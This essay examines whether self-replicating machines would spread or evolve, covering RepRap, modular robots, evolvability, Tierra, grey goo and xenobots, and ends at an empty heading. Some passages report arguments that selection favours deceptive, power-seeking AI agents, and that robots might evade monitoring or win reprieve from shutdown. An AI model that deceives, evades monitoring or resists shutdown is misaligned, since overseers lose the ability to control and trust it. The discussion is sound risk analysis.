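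Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) concluded that the idea of printers printing printers had largely failed. Its writer, who owned a RepRap and admired the project, thought that an "infinitesimal percentage" of owners printed other printers. The average printer could still have had more than one offspring if a few enthusiasts printed parts for hundreds of others, but most owners had little reason to copy their machine when a mass-produced commercial descendant cost much less. This supports the argument from cost, at least for machines whose owners just want more of them. The number of printers still grew quickly, with factories doing much of the copying.

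### Robots that build their own workforce

Like the Cornell robot, Abdel-Rahman's inchworm robots at MIT assemble more robots from ready-made pieces, but they do it to help build a larger structure. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) points out that one robot building a large structure spends more and more of its time travelling, so it may be quicker to build more robots first.

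A simplified example shows why copying might help, and why it would stop. Suppose a structure needs *W* blocks, a robot needs *c* blocks, and each robot places one block a minute. If *N* robots start on the structure immediately, they take *W*/*N* minutes. If each first builds a copy of itself, the job takes *c* + *W*/(2*N*) minutes. Copying therefore saves time only while *N* is less than *W*/(2*c*). With 10,000 blocks in the structure and 50 in each robot, the robots should double their number seven times, from one to 128, and then build the structure. The whole job takes about 430 minutes instead of 10,000. This ignores travel and collisions, which the MIT planner has to handle, but it shows how a program can make copies for a task without tending to make more.

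Earlier blocks were purely structural, but newer ones carry power and data from one block to the next, according to Popular Science's *These robots can build almost anything*. This makes it easier to assemble a robot from the blocks, but the added complexity makes the blocks harder for a robot to make.

Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the MIT centre where the team works, told MIT News in 2022 that a fully autonomous version was still years away. The group has continued to work on assembling large structures from small units. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Richard and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a fabrication machine typically cannot make anything larger than itself. RepRap shares this limit, but robots that build block by block can avoid it.

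### Robots that take in parts

Lipson's group, now at Columbia, returned to the subject with a different kind of module, a bar-shaped robot called a Truss Link (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024, *Robot Metabolism*). Each link can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres and contains two motors, batteries and a small computer with Wi-Fi. A magnet at each end can grip other links at almost any angle. The materials for one link cost more than $200.

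A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six links joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then combined into a flat shape like a diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base). The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66.5% faster down a slope.

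Wyder and colleagues call this robot metabolism. Under their rules, a growing robot may get physical help only from robots made of the same components, and may take in only energy and robot parts. These rules do not cover much of the help the robots received. An operator controlled the links from a keyboard, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements. The team also adapted the surroundings to the robot, adjusting the obstacle and the carpet over 37 attempts while the operator learned to fold the diamond. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

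To test whether links could form these shapes without an operator, the team ran 2,000 20-minute simulations with random commands. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of them, but the tetrahedron never did. Wyder and colleagues concluded that links could "grow" even if they acted at random, and that the tetrahedron would have appeared eventually with more runs. The second conclusion may be true, but the simulations give little support for it. Zero successes in 2,000 runs would be likely if the chance per run were one in a million, and unlikely if it were much above one in 700.

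In the experiment that came closest to copying, one robot helped to build another. A seven-link robot stood on a platform, reached down through a slot and lifted a flat group of links, which then closed up into a tetrahedron. This took about 10 minutes. The team tried various arrangements over 61 trials, and with the final arrangement, three of ten attempts produced a tetrahedron. Each new robot had six links and needed a seventh to match the robot that helped build it. A tetrahedron had already picked up a seventh link in the main experiment, so the links had performed every step of copying, though not in one continuous run. The materials for a seven-link copy would cost more than $1,400.

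The robots can also take parts from one another and replace a link whose battery has died. A machine that strips other machines for parts does not need a supplier, which bears on the argument about bottlenecks. But Truss Links can only use other Truss Links. If 700 links exist, they can form at most 100 seven-link robots, however often the robots take each other apart. A machine that could use the motors and chips in ordinary appliances would have a far larger supply of parts.

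### Making parts or putting them together

| Machine | Made by itself | Supplied from outside | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses's machine (2002) | Most of the assembly of a copy | Snap-together parts of 16 types | Help to finish the copy |
| Cube robot (2005) | The arrangement of four cubes | Complete cubes with the program installed; electricity | Refilling two feeding points |
| RepRap (2008) | Plastic parts, 48% of the total by number (13% with fasteners) | Motors, electronics, metal rods, fasteners, filament, electricity | Buying the other parts, assembly and adjustment |
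| MIT assemblers (2022) | Structures and robots, assembled from blocks | Blocks, including some that carry power and data | Making the blocks |
| Truss Link robots (2024) | Larger robots, assembled from links | Complete links with batteries; a specially shaped course | Operating the links from a keyboard |

None of these machines both makes parts and assembles them. RepRap needs people to do the assembly, and the others need people to make the parts. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes laboratories that have combined the two jobs. Because no 3D printer could then make a working robot complete with processor, battery, sensors and motors, these laboratories print the body, take the other components from a store, and use industrial robot arms to assemble everything. This could remove the need for a human assembler, but the system does not copy its printers or its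 arms.

An older proposal offers a way to judge progress. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a plan by the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel to start with a replicator made of a few complex parts. Each time the machine worked, its designers would double the number of parts and halve the complexity of each one, until it could build itself from primitive components or they hit an obstacle they could not overcome. A four-part machine would have 4,096 parts after ten doublings.

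Lipson's group has not moved in that direction. Its 2005 robot consisted of four cubes, each with one motor and powered from the table. Its 2024 robot consisted of seven Truss Links, which are no simpler, since each has two motors and carries its own batteries. The links cope better with disorder because they can join at odd angles and recover from some falls, but they needed an operator, while the cubes ran by themselves. The MIT blocks have also become more complex. In both cases, adding machinery to the supplied parts made the robots more capable but no closer to production closure.

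Simpler parts make assembly harder. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, a review of robots that work in groups, notes that self-reproduction becomes more difficult as the modules get finer. Moses's machine had simpler parts than the cube robot and could not finish a copy alone. RepRap is the only machine in the table that clearly came closer to closure, because it made some of its parts from plastic filament. But its share of self-made parts did not rise between its first two versions.

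None of these teams was trying to get as close to closure as possible, so their results don't show that it is out of reach. Jones and colleagues asked why a replicator on Earth should be self-sufficient when nearly all living things depend on other species. Wyder and colleagues kept their links as basic as the demonstration allowed and used off-the-shelf components so that others could repeat the work. The robots did not have to find their own energy or survive outdoors. Two generations of cubes are also too few to show whether a long line of copies would wear out or accumulate faults.

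RepRap provides some evidence about bottlenecks. Its designers insisted that any part the printer could not make should be cheap and widely available, because that would make copying more likely. Apart from the motors and electronics, nearly all of those parts came from ordinary hardware shops. Sales of electronics kits showed that there were at least 3,000 printers. Jones and colleagues estimated 4,500, because some people had built their own electronics. If that estimate is right, someone monitoring kit sales would have missed a third of the machines.

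## Would machines built for a task evolve into machines that spread?

The robots and printers built so far have had too few generations for anyone to watch them evolve. A larger population of self-replicating machines might change gradually until some multiplied whether or not their owners wanted more. The counterargument from cost is that people copy a machine made for a job only because it does the job. Whether that is right depends on how often copying produces a changed machine that still works, and on who controls which machines get copied.

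### What evolution needs

The biologist John Maynard Smith listed three conditions for evolution, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* applies to machines: multiplication, heredity (like produces like), and variation, which comes from slightly inexact copying. For natural selection to act, the variants must also differ in how many copies they leave. A robot with a blue casing might pass the colour on to its copies, but blue robots would have no tendency to become more common unless being blue helped them last longer or copy faster.

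Very few machines satisfy all of these conditions. Cornell's four-cube robot copied itself, but Eiben and colleagues point out that it could not evolve, because it had no genetic encoding and its replicas were identical to it. Smartphones are numerous and vary slightly, but a crooked button on one phone is not passed on to later phones, because the factory makes every phone from one master design.

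It also matters which design each machine copies. Suppose a copy can differ from its model by up to 1%. If every machine copies the original design, the thousandth generation will still be within 1% of it. If each machine copies its parent instead, the differences can add up until later machines are far from the original. Designers who want to prevent evolution would therefore prefer every machine to copy the original.

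### Why small changes usually break a machine

The main reason to doubt that machines would evolve by accident comes from Drexler. His paper *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems* contrasts organic-style systems, such as animals, with mechanical-style systems, such as engines. In his own summary, which Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reproduces, he argues that an evolvable system must regularly tolerate, and occasionally benefit from, significant structural changes that happen one at a time and without coordination. To tolerate a change, the system must still work well enough to compete with systems that have not changed.

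Animals' bodies can often adjust to a change in one part. If a mutation makes a leg bone slightly longer, the muscles, skin and blood vessels grow to fit it. If a gear in a gearbox comes out slightly larger, nothing else adjusts, and its teeth jam against those of the next gear. To fit a larger gear, someone has to move a shaft and enlarge the housing at the same time. An engineer can work out these changes on paper, even if the intermediate designs would never run. Machines evolving through random variation would have to build each intermediate design, and each one would have to work.

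*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, on why organisms evolve more readily than designed machines. He argues that organisms reached their present designs through a long series of small mutations that worked, so other working designs tend to be only a small change away. A human designer makes much larger changes and tends to arrive at a design containing precise patterns that break easily. A random manufacturing error is unlikely to turn such a design into another one that works.

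Two readers of Futurismic were not convinced. One had found that some programs still largely work after losing random sections of their source code, and that a computer can run with a partly defective disk. The other complained that people count an organism as working if it survives and reproduces, but a machine only if it performs perfectly.

The complaint about a double standard matters for self-replicating machines. The owner of a mining robot that can no longer mine but can still copy itself would call it broken, but it could have as many descendants as any other robot, or more. There are usually many more ways to disable a function than to improve one, so such mutations would be comparatively common. Drexler's argument is therefore better at showing that a machine will not easily gain new abilities than at showing that it will keep doing its job.

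### Changing the description instead of the machine

A short comment from the Foresight Institute on Drexler's paper accepts his contrast but disputes his conclusion. It argues that evolution acts on the genome, or in a machine's case its description, and not on the body. Whether machines can evolve therefore depends on whether small changes to that description can lead from one working design to another. A body made of rigid, precise parts could evolve if a small change to its description produced a large, coordinated change in the body.

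The comment's example is a machine that contains quarter-inch pipe. Switching to half-inch pipe would require new pipes, fittings, valves and supports, which might take ten mutations if the machine's description lists each part separately. But a compressed description could give the diameter once and have the other sizes derived from it during construction, so one mutation would be enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that any given number in the description changes to the required value in one copy out of 1,000. With the compressed description, only one number has to change, so half-inch machines appear about once in every 1,000 copies. If ten numbers have to change independently in the same copy, they appear once in 10³⁰ copies.

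Research on evolving robots supports the comment. *Phenotypic complexity and evolvability in evolving robots* defines evolvability as the propensity to improve through genetic variation, and notes that most work on robots with changeable bodies has focused on how the genotype (the description) gives rise to the body. Karl Sims's simulated creatures are an early and influential example. Each creature's genotype is a network of instructions for making body parts. The connections can loop back, so one set of instructions can produce a whole row of similar parts, and a single mutation can alter every part in the row.

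Von Neumann similarly thought that a machine's description should set out the steps for building it, like a recipe, rather than the pieces and how they fit together, like a blueprint. Changing an early step in a recipe can transform the result, while changing a late step may only adjust a detail, so recipes give evolution both large and small variations to work with. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* therefore recommends a blueprint for anyone who wants a machine that cannot evolve.

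Drexler concluded that a self-replicating molecular system need not be able to evolve, and that building one that can would be "a distinct and challenging goal". The reply does not refute this, since somebody would still have to create the compressed description. But engineers have other reasons to create one. Mechanical design software commonly lets them define one dimension and make others depend on it, because that makes products easier to revise. They could make a machine more evolvable without intending to.

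A compressed description cannot remove the physical limits on the machine that reads it. A mutation that calls for half-inch pipe is useless if the parent can only make pipe up to three-eighths of an inch. If the parent buys its pipe, the mutation may be just as useless unless someone also changes the order. So compressed descriptions would help evolution adjust the sizes and proportions of parts that a machine can already make or obtain, but they would do much less to help a machine without a chip factory acquire one.

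Many machines also have settings that can change without affecting their bodies. Suppose a building robot has a rule to copy itself whenever more than 10,000 blocks of work remain. If an error changes 10,000 to 1,000, the robot's parts still fit and work, but it makes copies when it should be building. The number of copies a machine makes could be among the easiest things about it to change, if the rule for copying is in its own program and its copies inherit that program. Checking the program before each copy could catch the error.

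### Defects that copies inherit

Checking a machine's program would not catch a change elsewhere in the machine. Phoenix gave the example of a robot arm with a construction error that makes the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, even though the blueprint is unchanged. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Yudkowsky compared this possibility to prion diseases, in which a misfolded protein makes other proteins misfold in the same way without any mutation in DNA.

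A 3D printer could plausibly pass a physical fault to its copies even if its digital design files are perfect. If its two horizontal axes meet at 89 degrees instead of 90, the parts it prints will be slightly skewed, and a printer assembled from them may also be out of square. RepRap users interrupt this inheritance when they adjust a new printer with measuring instruments. A machine that assembled its own copies would need to do the same, using instruments that had not inherited the fault.

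A machine can pass physical defects to its copies even when its digital files are copied perfectly. But these defects are a poor basis for extensive evolution, because only a few are both mild enough for a machine to survive and of a kind that it reproduces in its offspring. A file of a million bits, by contrast, can take an enormous number of forms, and a machine can copy any of them equally well. In a precise machine, most inheritable defects would make the next copy worse, so a line that accumulated them would be more likely to die out than to improve.

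### How many copies it takes

Cost affects evolution by limiting the number of copies, each of which may carry a heritable change. Let *N* be the number of copies, *u* the fraction that carry such a change, and *v* the fraction of those changes that leave a working machine. The expected number of working variants is *N* × *u* × *v*.

Suppose that one copy in 1,000 carries a heritable change and that one such change in a million produces a working variant. A billion copies would then yield about one working variant. The 4,500 or so RepRaps and related machines of 2010 would have yielded about 0.0000045, even if every one of them had been a copy of another. The 524,288 lunar factories that the NASA study's growth table shows after twenty working years would yield about 0.0005.

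If each copy costs *m*, the expected cost of one working variant is *m*/(*uv*). The table below shows this cost for different fractions of changes that work, assuming that one copy in 1,000 carries a change and each copy costs $100.

| Fraction of changes that work | Copies per working variant | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 billion | $100 billion |
| One in 10,000 | 10 million | $1 billion |
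| One in 100 | 100,000 | $10 million |

Making a design 10,000 times as evolvable has the same effect as making it 10,000 times cheaper to copy. Nobody has to fund this evolution deliberately, because if the machines are useful, their owners will pay for the copies anyway.

A shortage of vitamin parts limits evolution as well as growth. If suppliers provide enough parts for only 1,000 copies a year, a working variant would appear about once in a million years at the least favourable odds in the table, and about once in a century at the most favourable.

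Even then, a variant may disappear before it has any effect. In the steady-rate model of population growth, a line that starts with one machine has a probability of *T*/*L* of dying out by chance, where *T* is a machine's replication time and *L* is its working life. If replication takes two years and a machine works for five, the probability is 40%.

Turning a machine that depends on a factory into one that can survive and copy itself outside it would take many changes. If each change helps a machine leave more copies, the changes can build up one at a time, with each variant becoming common before the next change arises. But two changes that are useless separately may have to arise in the same copy. If each arises independently in one copy in a billion, both arise together in one copy in 10¹⁸. High fabrication costs give the most protection in this case, because making that many copies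 would be unaffordable.

### A robot that breeds robots

The odds in these examples are invented, and the closest thing to a measurement gives a much higher figure for *v*. *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes a "mother robot", an industrial arm that builds small crawling robots out of cubes and hot glue. The larger cubes are 6 centimetres across and contain a motor, a battery and a small computer, while the smaller ones are plain wood.

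Each crawling robot has a genome with up to five genes, one for each cube. A gene specifies which kind of cube to pick up, how to turn it, where to glue it and how its motor should move. The arm builds the robot and carries it to a test area, where the robot crawls for four or eight seconds while an overhead camera records how far it gets. A program then keeps the fastest robots unchanged for the next generation and fills the other places by mutating a genome or combining two. Faster robots are more likely to become parents.

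The team ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. The arm succeeded in about 96% of its builds. The average speed of the best three robots rose in every experiment, by between 44% and 139% (from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres per second). Iida wrote in *How we built a robot that can evolve* that the process was repeated "hundreds of times", which fits the number of robots but not of generations.

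Before anything was built, a program rejected genomes for robots that had no motor, were too heavy for the arm to lift, would topple over, or had a motor that would hit a neighbouring cube. About 81% of random mutations passed this check for robots with one cube and about 45% for robots with three, compared with one in a million in the invented example.

This is good evidence for the Foresight comment. Rigid bodies can vary easily if someone has written their description with variation in mind, as Brodbeck and colleagues did. Their genome is a recipe in which each gene leaves the structure in a state the next gene can continue from.

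This work is weaker evidence about self-replicating machines, because passing the check is much easier than making a copy. A crawler with a cube in the wrong place may still crawl, but a replicator with a misplaced part in its gripper may never complete another machine. The failure rate almost tripled when the number of cubes rose from one to three, and the NASA team assumed that its lunar factory would have about a million parts. People also took the robots apart after each test and cleaned off the glue. In the last experiment, they held up robots that would have fallen over during construction and disabled motors that might have caused damage.

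### When people control the copying

The crawling robots became faster because the program scored them only on speed. A tendency to copy itself would have given a robot no advantage, since only the arm could build the next generation.

A Human Progress article about artificial intelligence distinguishes domesticated animals from feral ones by whether people control their reproduction. Dog breeders select strongly against aggression towards people, so a dog that attacks someone is unlikely to have puppies. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam and choose their own mates. By this standard, the crawling robots are thoroughly domesticated, as are machines that a factory copies from a master design. The argument from task-specific design is strongest for such machines, provided that people copy only the ones that do the job.

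Selecting machines for how well they do a job can still produce machines that nobody wants, which Eiben and colleagues call the *maladaptation risk*. Robots that evolve to build something might take houses apart for the stones, or cut up car tyres for the rubber, because selection rewards success at the task regardless of other consequences. Brodbeck and colleagues anticipated a mild version of this problem. They checked each genome before building it, partly because they thought evolution might produce designs that exploited loopholes in the construction rules.

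The tests also have to reveal whatever matters. A test of a few seconds can show how fast a robot crawls, but it would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in a thousand hours, and that fault could spread to every descendant. But none of this makes a robot multiply on its own, so an owner who discovers that the robots are dismantling houses can stop making them.

Iida's reassurance about his own robots depends on the same kind of control. In his article, he explains that the children are too simple to become mothers, which is a good reason not to worry about these robots. He adds that this could change as the technology advances, but that the robots will "always" remain within expected boundaries and under control. The present robots are not evidence for that prediction. If the children became mothers, the researchers would lose the most important limit on which robots have offspring.

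### When machines control their own copying

Suppose an owner lets machines copy themselves whenever they have the materials, to avoid deciding when to make each new one. Each machine spends half its time making goods and half making copies. A copy takes a year of full-time work, so each machine needs two years to make one. Then an error disables the goods-making program in one machine, which now spends all its time copying.

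The ordinary machines multiply at a rate of 0.5 − 1/*L* per year, where *L* is their working life, and the faulty line multiplies at 1 − 1/*L*. Wear reduces both rates equally, so the ratio of faulty machines to ordinary ones grows by a factor of *e*⁰·⁵, or about 1.65, every year. If the faulty line starts as one machine in a million, it matches the ordinary machines in number after about 28 years, or after about 2.3 years if a copy takes one month at full effort instead of a year.

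An owner who inspected each machine's output before letting the machine copy itself would end the faulty line immediately. Without that inspection, building the machines for a task gives no protection, because a machine that neglects the task has more time to reproduce. A shortage of parts would limit the total number of machines, but the machines that used the available parts fastest would still increase their share.

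Thomas Ray, an ecologist, created something like this in software in the early 1990s. His system, Tierra, began with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself in a computer's memory. Random errors altered the copies, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted old programs to make room. Ray set the programs no task, so they were selected only for how well they lasted and copied themselves.

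Parasites soon appeared, though nobody had designed them. One kind had only 45 instructions and had lost the code needed for copying. It reproduced by running the copying code of a neighbouring program, and because it was so short, it took less time to copy. Programs that resisted these parasites evolved later, also without anyone designing them.

Tierra shows that losing an ability can help a replicator spread if something nearby can supply what is missing. A physical equivalent would be a machine that had lost its equipment for making parts and took them from other machines instead. Lipson's Truss Links can already take parts from one another, though under an operator's control. But Tierra avoided both obstacles that physical machines face. Copying a program took almost no resources, and because small random changes usually break ordinary machine code, Ray designed a programming language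 in which programs often still worked after such changes. He had to build in this capacity to evolve, which Drexler thought mechanical systems would lack.

Attempts to remove unwanted machines would also be a source of selection. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* mentions bacteria that have become resistant to antibiotics, along with anecdotal reports that more elephants are being born without tusks because hunters kill those that have them. If people found and destroyed runaway machines by following their radio signals, a machine with a broken transmitter would be more likely to leave copies, and its copies might inherit the fault.

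Eiben and colleagues consider this kind of escape more realistic than robots finding a way to reproduce outside the facility that makes them. Robots might evade monitoring by no longer sharing data about their operation. The designers would then have to keep changing their controls as the robots changed.

The same paper uses the term *multiplication risk* for the possibility that robots reproduce so quickly that they use up space, energy and raw materials. It compares this to a plague of locusts, in which each insect is harmless but the swarm can cause famine. It argues that such robots would not need human-level intelligence to do a lot of damage, which seems right. But the comparison leaves out how easily locusts reproduce. They grow from eggs by eating plants, whereas a robot needs motors and chips.

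### When people's choices help a design to spread

A design can also spread if its machines develop features that lead people to copy them. This does not require the machines to control their own copying or make their own chips.

Eiben and colleagues suggest that robots might evolve big eyes, pleasing sounds or appealing ways of moving. A person who had grown fond of such a robot might give it extra energy, let it reproduce or refuse to switch it off. The robot would not need to intend to manipulate anyone. If people preferred to copy robots with slightly larger eyes, later robots would tend to have larger eyes. People would still control every act of copying, but they would no longer choose designs only for how well the robots did their job.

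This could also lead to what Eiben and colleagues call the *domination risk*, in which robots become so much more capable or dependable than people that they end up arranging people's lives. They describe this as an emergent result of how the robots function rather than a direct effect of selection. It is the vaguest of their three risks and the least connected to copying, since a single widely used machine might have the same effect.

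Competition between owners can have a similar effect, and the fullest version of this argument concerns software. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that rival companies and armed forces will adopt whichever AI agents work best, and that an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" will generally outperform one that must never break it, because it has more options. Deceptive and power-seeking agents would then spread although nobody wanted those traits for their own sake. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich are less worried in *The Selfish Machine*, since people still control which systems get copied, but they agree that AI systems reproducing unsupervised could be a grave danger. In April 2026 the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research announced a warning from the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher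 Luc Steels that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates these with domestication and going feral, and thinks that present systems are domesticated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding how the animals worked inside, but he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think that regulators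 need measurable thresholds before they can use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems.

Hendrycks's point about competition only partly applies to physical machines. A company might well prefer mining robots that copy themselves without waiting for permission, because they would open a new mine sooner than a competitor's robots. Other companies might then feel they had to follow. But somebody would still have to buy parts for every robot, and a company has no reason to buy parts for robots that have stopped mining. The only purchase software agents need in order to multiply is computing power.

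People can also supply the variation. RepRap users switched to plain bearings, which the printer could make, without waiting for a random error to produce one that fit. Drexler observed that designers can make many coordinated changes at once and learn from intermediate designs that would not work as machines. A series of owners who each wanted a cheaper copy could therefore bring a machine much closer to making all its own parts, even if none of them wanted a machine that spreads. This would take far fewer copies than random mutation would need.

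## Which replicators are cheap to copy?

A robot needs new motors and chips every time it copies itself, and somebody has to pay for them. The argument that cost limits the danger depends on this expense, so it should be weakest for replicators that can get everything they need for free. The main candidates are molecular machines, living cells and computer programs. The first replicator of each kind may be extremely hard to make, but later copies may cost almost nothing.

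### Machines that build with atoms

In the grey goo scenario, somebody releases a machine about the size of a bacterium that takes living things apart and builds copies of itself from the pieces. The copies do the same until little of the biosphere remains. Robert Freitas, who co-wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, prefers the term *global ecophagy*, which means eating the environment. Nobody has built such a machine, and some researchers, including the chemist Richard Smalley, have doubted that assembling things atom by atom is feasible.

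If a self-replicating machine that builds with atoms is feasible, its parts would be much easier to supply than a robot's. A robot needs bearings accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre, but carbon atoms are chemically identical, so they don't need to be ground or measured.

Small machines can also collect the energy they need more quickly. Suppose a solar-powered machine is a solid sphere of radius *r*. The energy needed to build a copy depends on the machine's mass, which grows as *r*³, but the sunlight it catches depends on its cross-section, which grows as *r*², so the time needed to collect enough energy grows in proportion to *r*. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that a sphere with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre would need between about 3 and 15 hours. On the same assumptions,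 a sphere with a radius of one metre would need hundreds of years. A large machine can catch more sunlight by spreading out solar panels, as the lunar factory would, but then it has to make the panels.

Freitas wrote his paper soon after Joy's essay appeared, to work out how quickly grey goo could consume the biosphere. Ordinary rock would be a poor source of carbon and energy for it. Rock contains little carbon, and its natural radioactivity releases less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, whereas designs for nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Living matter supplies both carbon and energy. Freitas put its total mass at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, about 23% of it carbon, enough for roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon-rich machines.

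The smallest replicator he thought plausible has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. It has two arms, each of which puts about a million molecules in place every second, and he estimated that it could copy itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. If each new part starts work as soon as it is finished, a starting mass *M*₀ grows to *M* in a time

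*t* = *T* ln(*M*/*M*₀),

where *T* is the replication time. With Freitas's numbers, one machine becomes 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. If a machine has to be complete before it can start copying, the population needs about 109 doublings, which take three hours.

This calculation ignores distance. Machines that drifted on the wind from a single place would take about a month to reach the whole world.

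### Waste heat

It also leaves out heat, which is a more serious limit. Freitas assumed that the machines would give off 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter they converted, or 5 × 10²³ joules for the whole biosphere. Releasing that much in three hours would heat the Earth's surface almost 300 times as strongly as the Sun does. His formula, which assumes that the planet cools only by radiating into space, gives a surface temperature of nearly 900 °C. Wood can catch fire at about 230 °C, so the living matter would burn before the machines could convert it.

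They could avoid this by working more slowly. If the Earth were 4 °C warmer, it would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more, about a thousand times the power humanity was using when Freitas wrote. Dividing 5 × 10²³ joules by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Freitas thought that climate scientists would notice a rise of about this size immediately, and that 20 months would be plenty of time to mount a defence.

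The 20-month figure is uncertain. Freitas took the 100 megajoules per kilogram from Drexler's estimate for finished product, but applied it to all living matter, only 23% of which could become machinery. Counting only the machinery would cut the time to between four and five months. The time also depends on how efficient the machines are. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, which would let them work a thousand times faster for the same warming. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and doubted that early nanomachines would be much more efficient than life, which takes in about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon it fixes.

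Global warming would also be a late sign of a fast replicator. Freitas worked through a case in which the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds until the average surface temperature reaches 27 °C. They would then weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, only a thousandth of 1% of the biosphere. Without other obstacles, one machine could multiply to that mass in less than three hours. The remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months, so heat would do more to slow the destruction than to give early warning of it. Local hot spots might appear sooner, and Freitas wanted infrared satellites to look for them.

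A warning is useful only if people have some way to respond. Freitas proposed defensive nanorobots that would collect or disable the replicators, and assumed that the defenders would have technology as good as the attackers'. In a reply that Freitas and Merkle quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Joy said that such a defence looked so dangerous that he could not imagine anyone deploying it.

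### Could a machine eat anything?

Grey goo would probably copy itself more slowly than these figures suggest, because living matter is a mixture of wood, fat, shell, protein and other materials. A machine that fed on all of it would need different tools to break down different materials, and would have to build those tools into every copy. Freitas's 70 million atoms are a minimum for two arms, a simple computer and little more, so a machine that could also break down all these materials would probably take longer than 100 seconds to copy. Even after billions of years of evolution, the fastest-growing bacteria still need particular foods and a narrow range of temperature and acidity.

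Living matter also contains the wrong proportions of some elements. Sulphur made up between 3.65% and 7.98% of the machine in the designs Freitas examined, but it makes up only about 0.2% of the human body, which he used to represent living matter. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take 19 to 41 times as long, which would turn 100 seconds into as much as 68 minutes. The lunar factory had a similar problem with copper. A designer could look for a substitute, and Freitas thought careful design could largely solve the milder shortages of phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine.

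Energy might also limit replication. Diamond stores several times as much chemical energy by volume as wood or protein, so machines made of diamond-like material might run out of fuel before they had used all the carbon. The organisms the carbon came from would still be dead, and the unused carbon could end up in the air as carbon dioxide.

These objections make a machine that eats everything in hours very unlikely. They do not rule out an artificial replicator that lives on natural matter, since bacteria already live on it. They are also weaker against a machine that eats only one thing. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk came from simple replicators that feed on a single energy-rich material found in many places, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in roads.

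The strongest protection against grey goo at present is the difficulty of making the first machine. Once that machine existed, the difficulty would no longer protect anyone, because the machine would build more of itself. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the effects of molecular manufacturing, drew up a list of five abilities the machine would need, which Freitas and Merkle quote. It would have to move around, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry and interpret its own blueprints, turn random chemicals into simple feedstock, and turn the feedstock into more machines, all in one tiny package. The Center held that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident. Freitas had been more careful in 2000, when he called an accident highly unlikely except in experiments that deliberately try to evolve artificial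 life.

### Frog cells that gather frog cells

Cells are molecular machines that already copy themselves. A bacterium takes in ordinary molecules and makes another bacterium, and nobody has to buy the parts. But something built out of cells can't necessarily copy itself.

*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) described small clumps of frog cells, popularly known as xenobots, that could make more clumps. The team took stem cells from frog embryos and let them stick together into balls of about 3,000 cells. After a few days the balls grew tiny beating hairs, which let them swim. The team then put 12 of them in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls swam, they happened to push some of the loose cells into piles. Over five days, piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming balls. No new balls formed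 in dishes that contained only loose cells, so the parents' movement was necessary.

The researchers then moved the offspring to a new dish and gave them fresh cells. Copying stopped after one generation in four of the five trials and after two in the fifth. The offspring were smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to swim.

To extend the process, the team used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly altered the shape of simulated parents and kept the shapes that produced the most generations. It found a C-shape, which is better at collecting loose cells. The researchers then sculpted real C-shaped parents by hand. These averaged three generations over three trials and reached four in one, compared with an average of 1.2 for balls. Their offspring were larger, which preserved some of the benefit, but they were balls rather than C-shapes.

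Like the Cornell cube robot, the xenobots rearranged complete, complicated units that people had supplied. Their cells cost far less than motorised cubes, but this does not make xenobots likely to spread, because ponds do not contain tens of thousands of loose frog stem cells and xenobots live for only 10 to 14 days on the energy stored in their cells. Kriegman and colleagues hoped that such replicators might eventually do an exponentially growing amount of useful work. In their simulation of xenobots assembling small electric circuits, however, the amount of work grew only with the square of time.

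### Mirror bacteria

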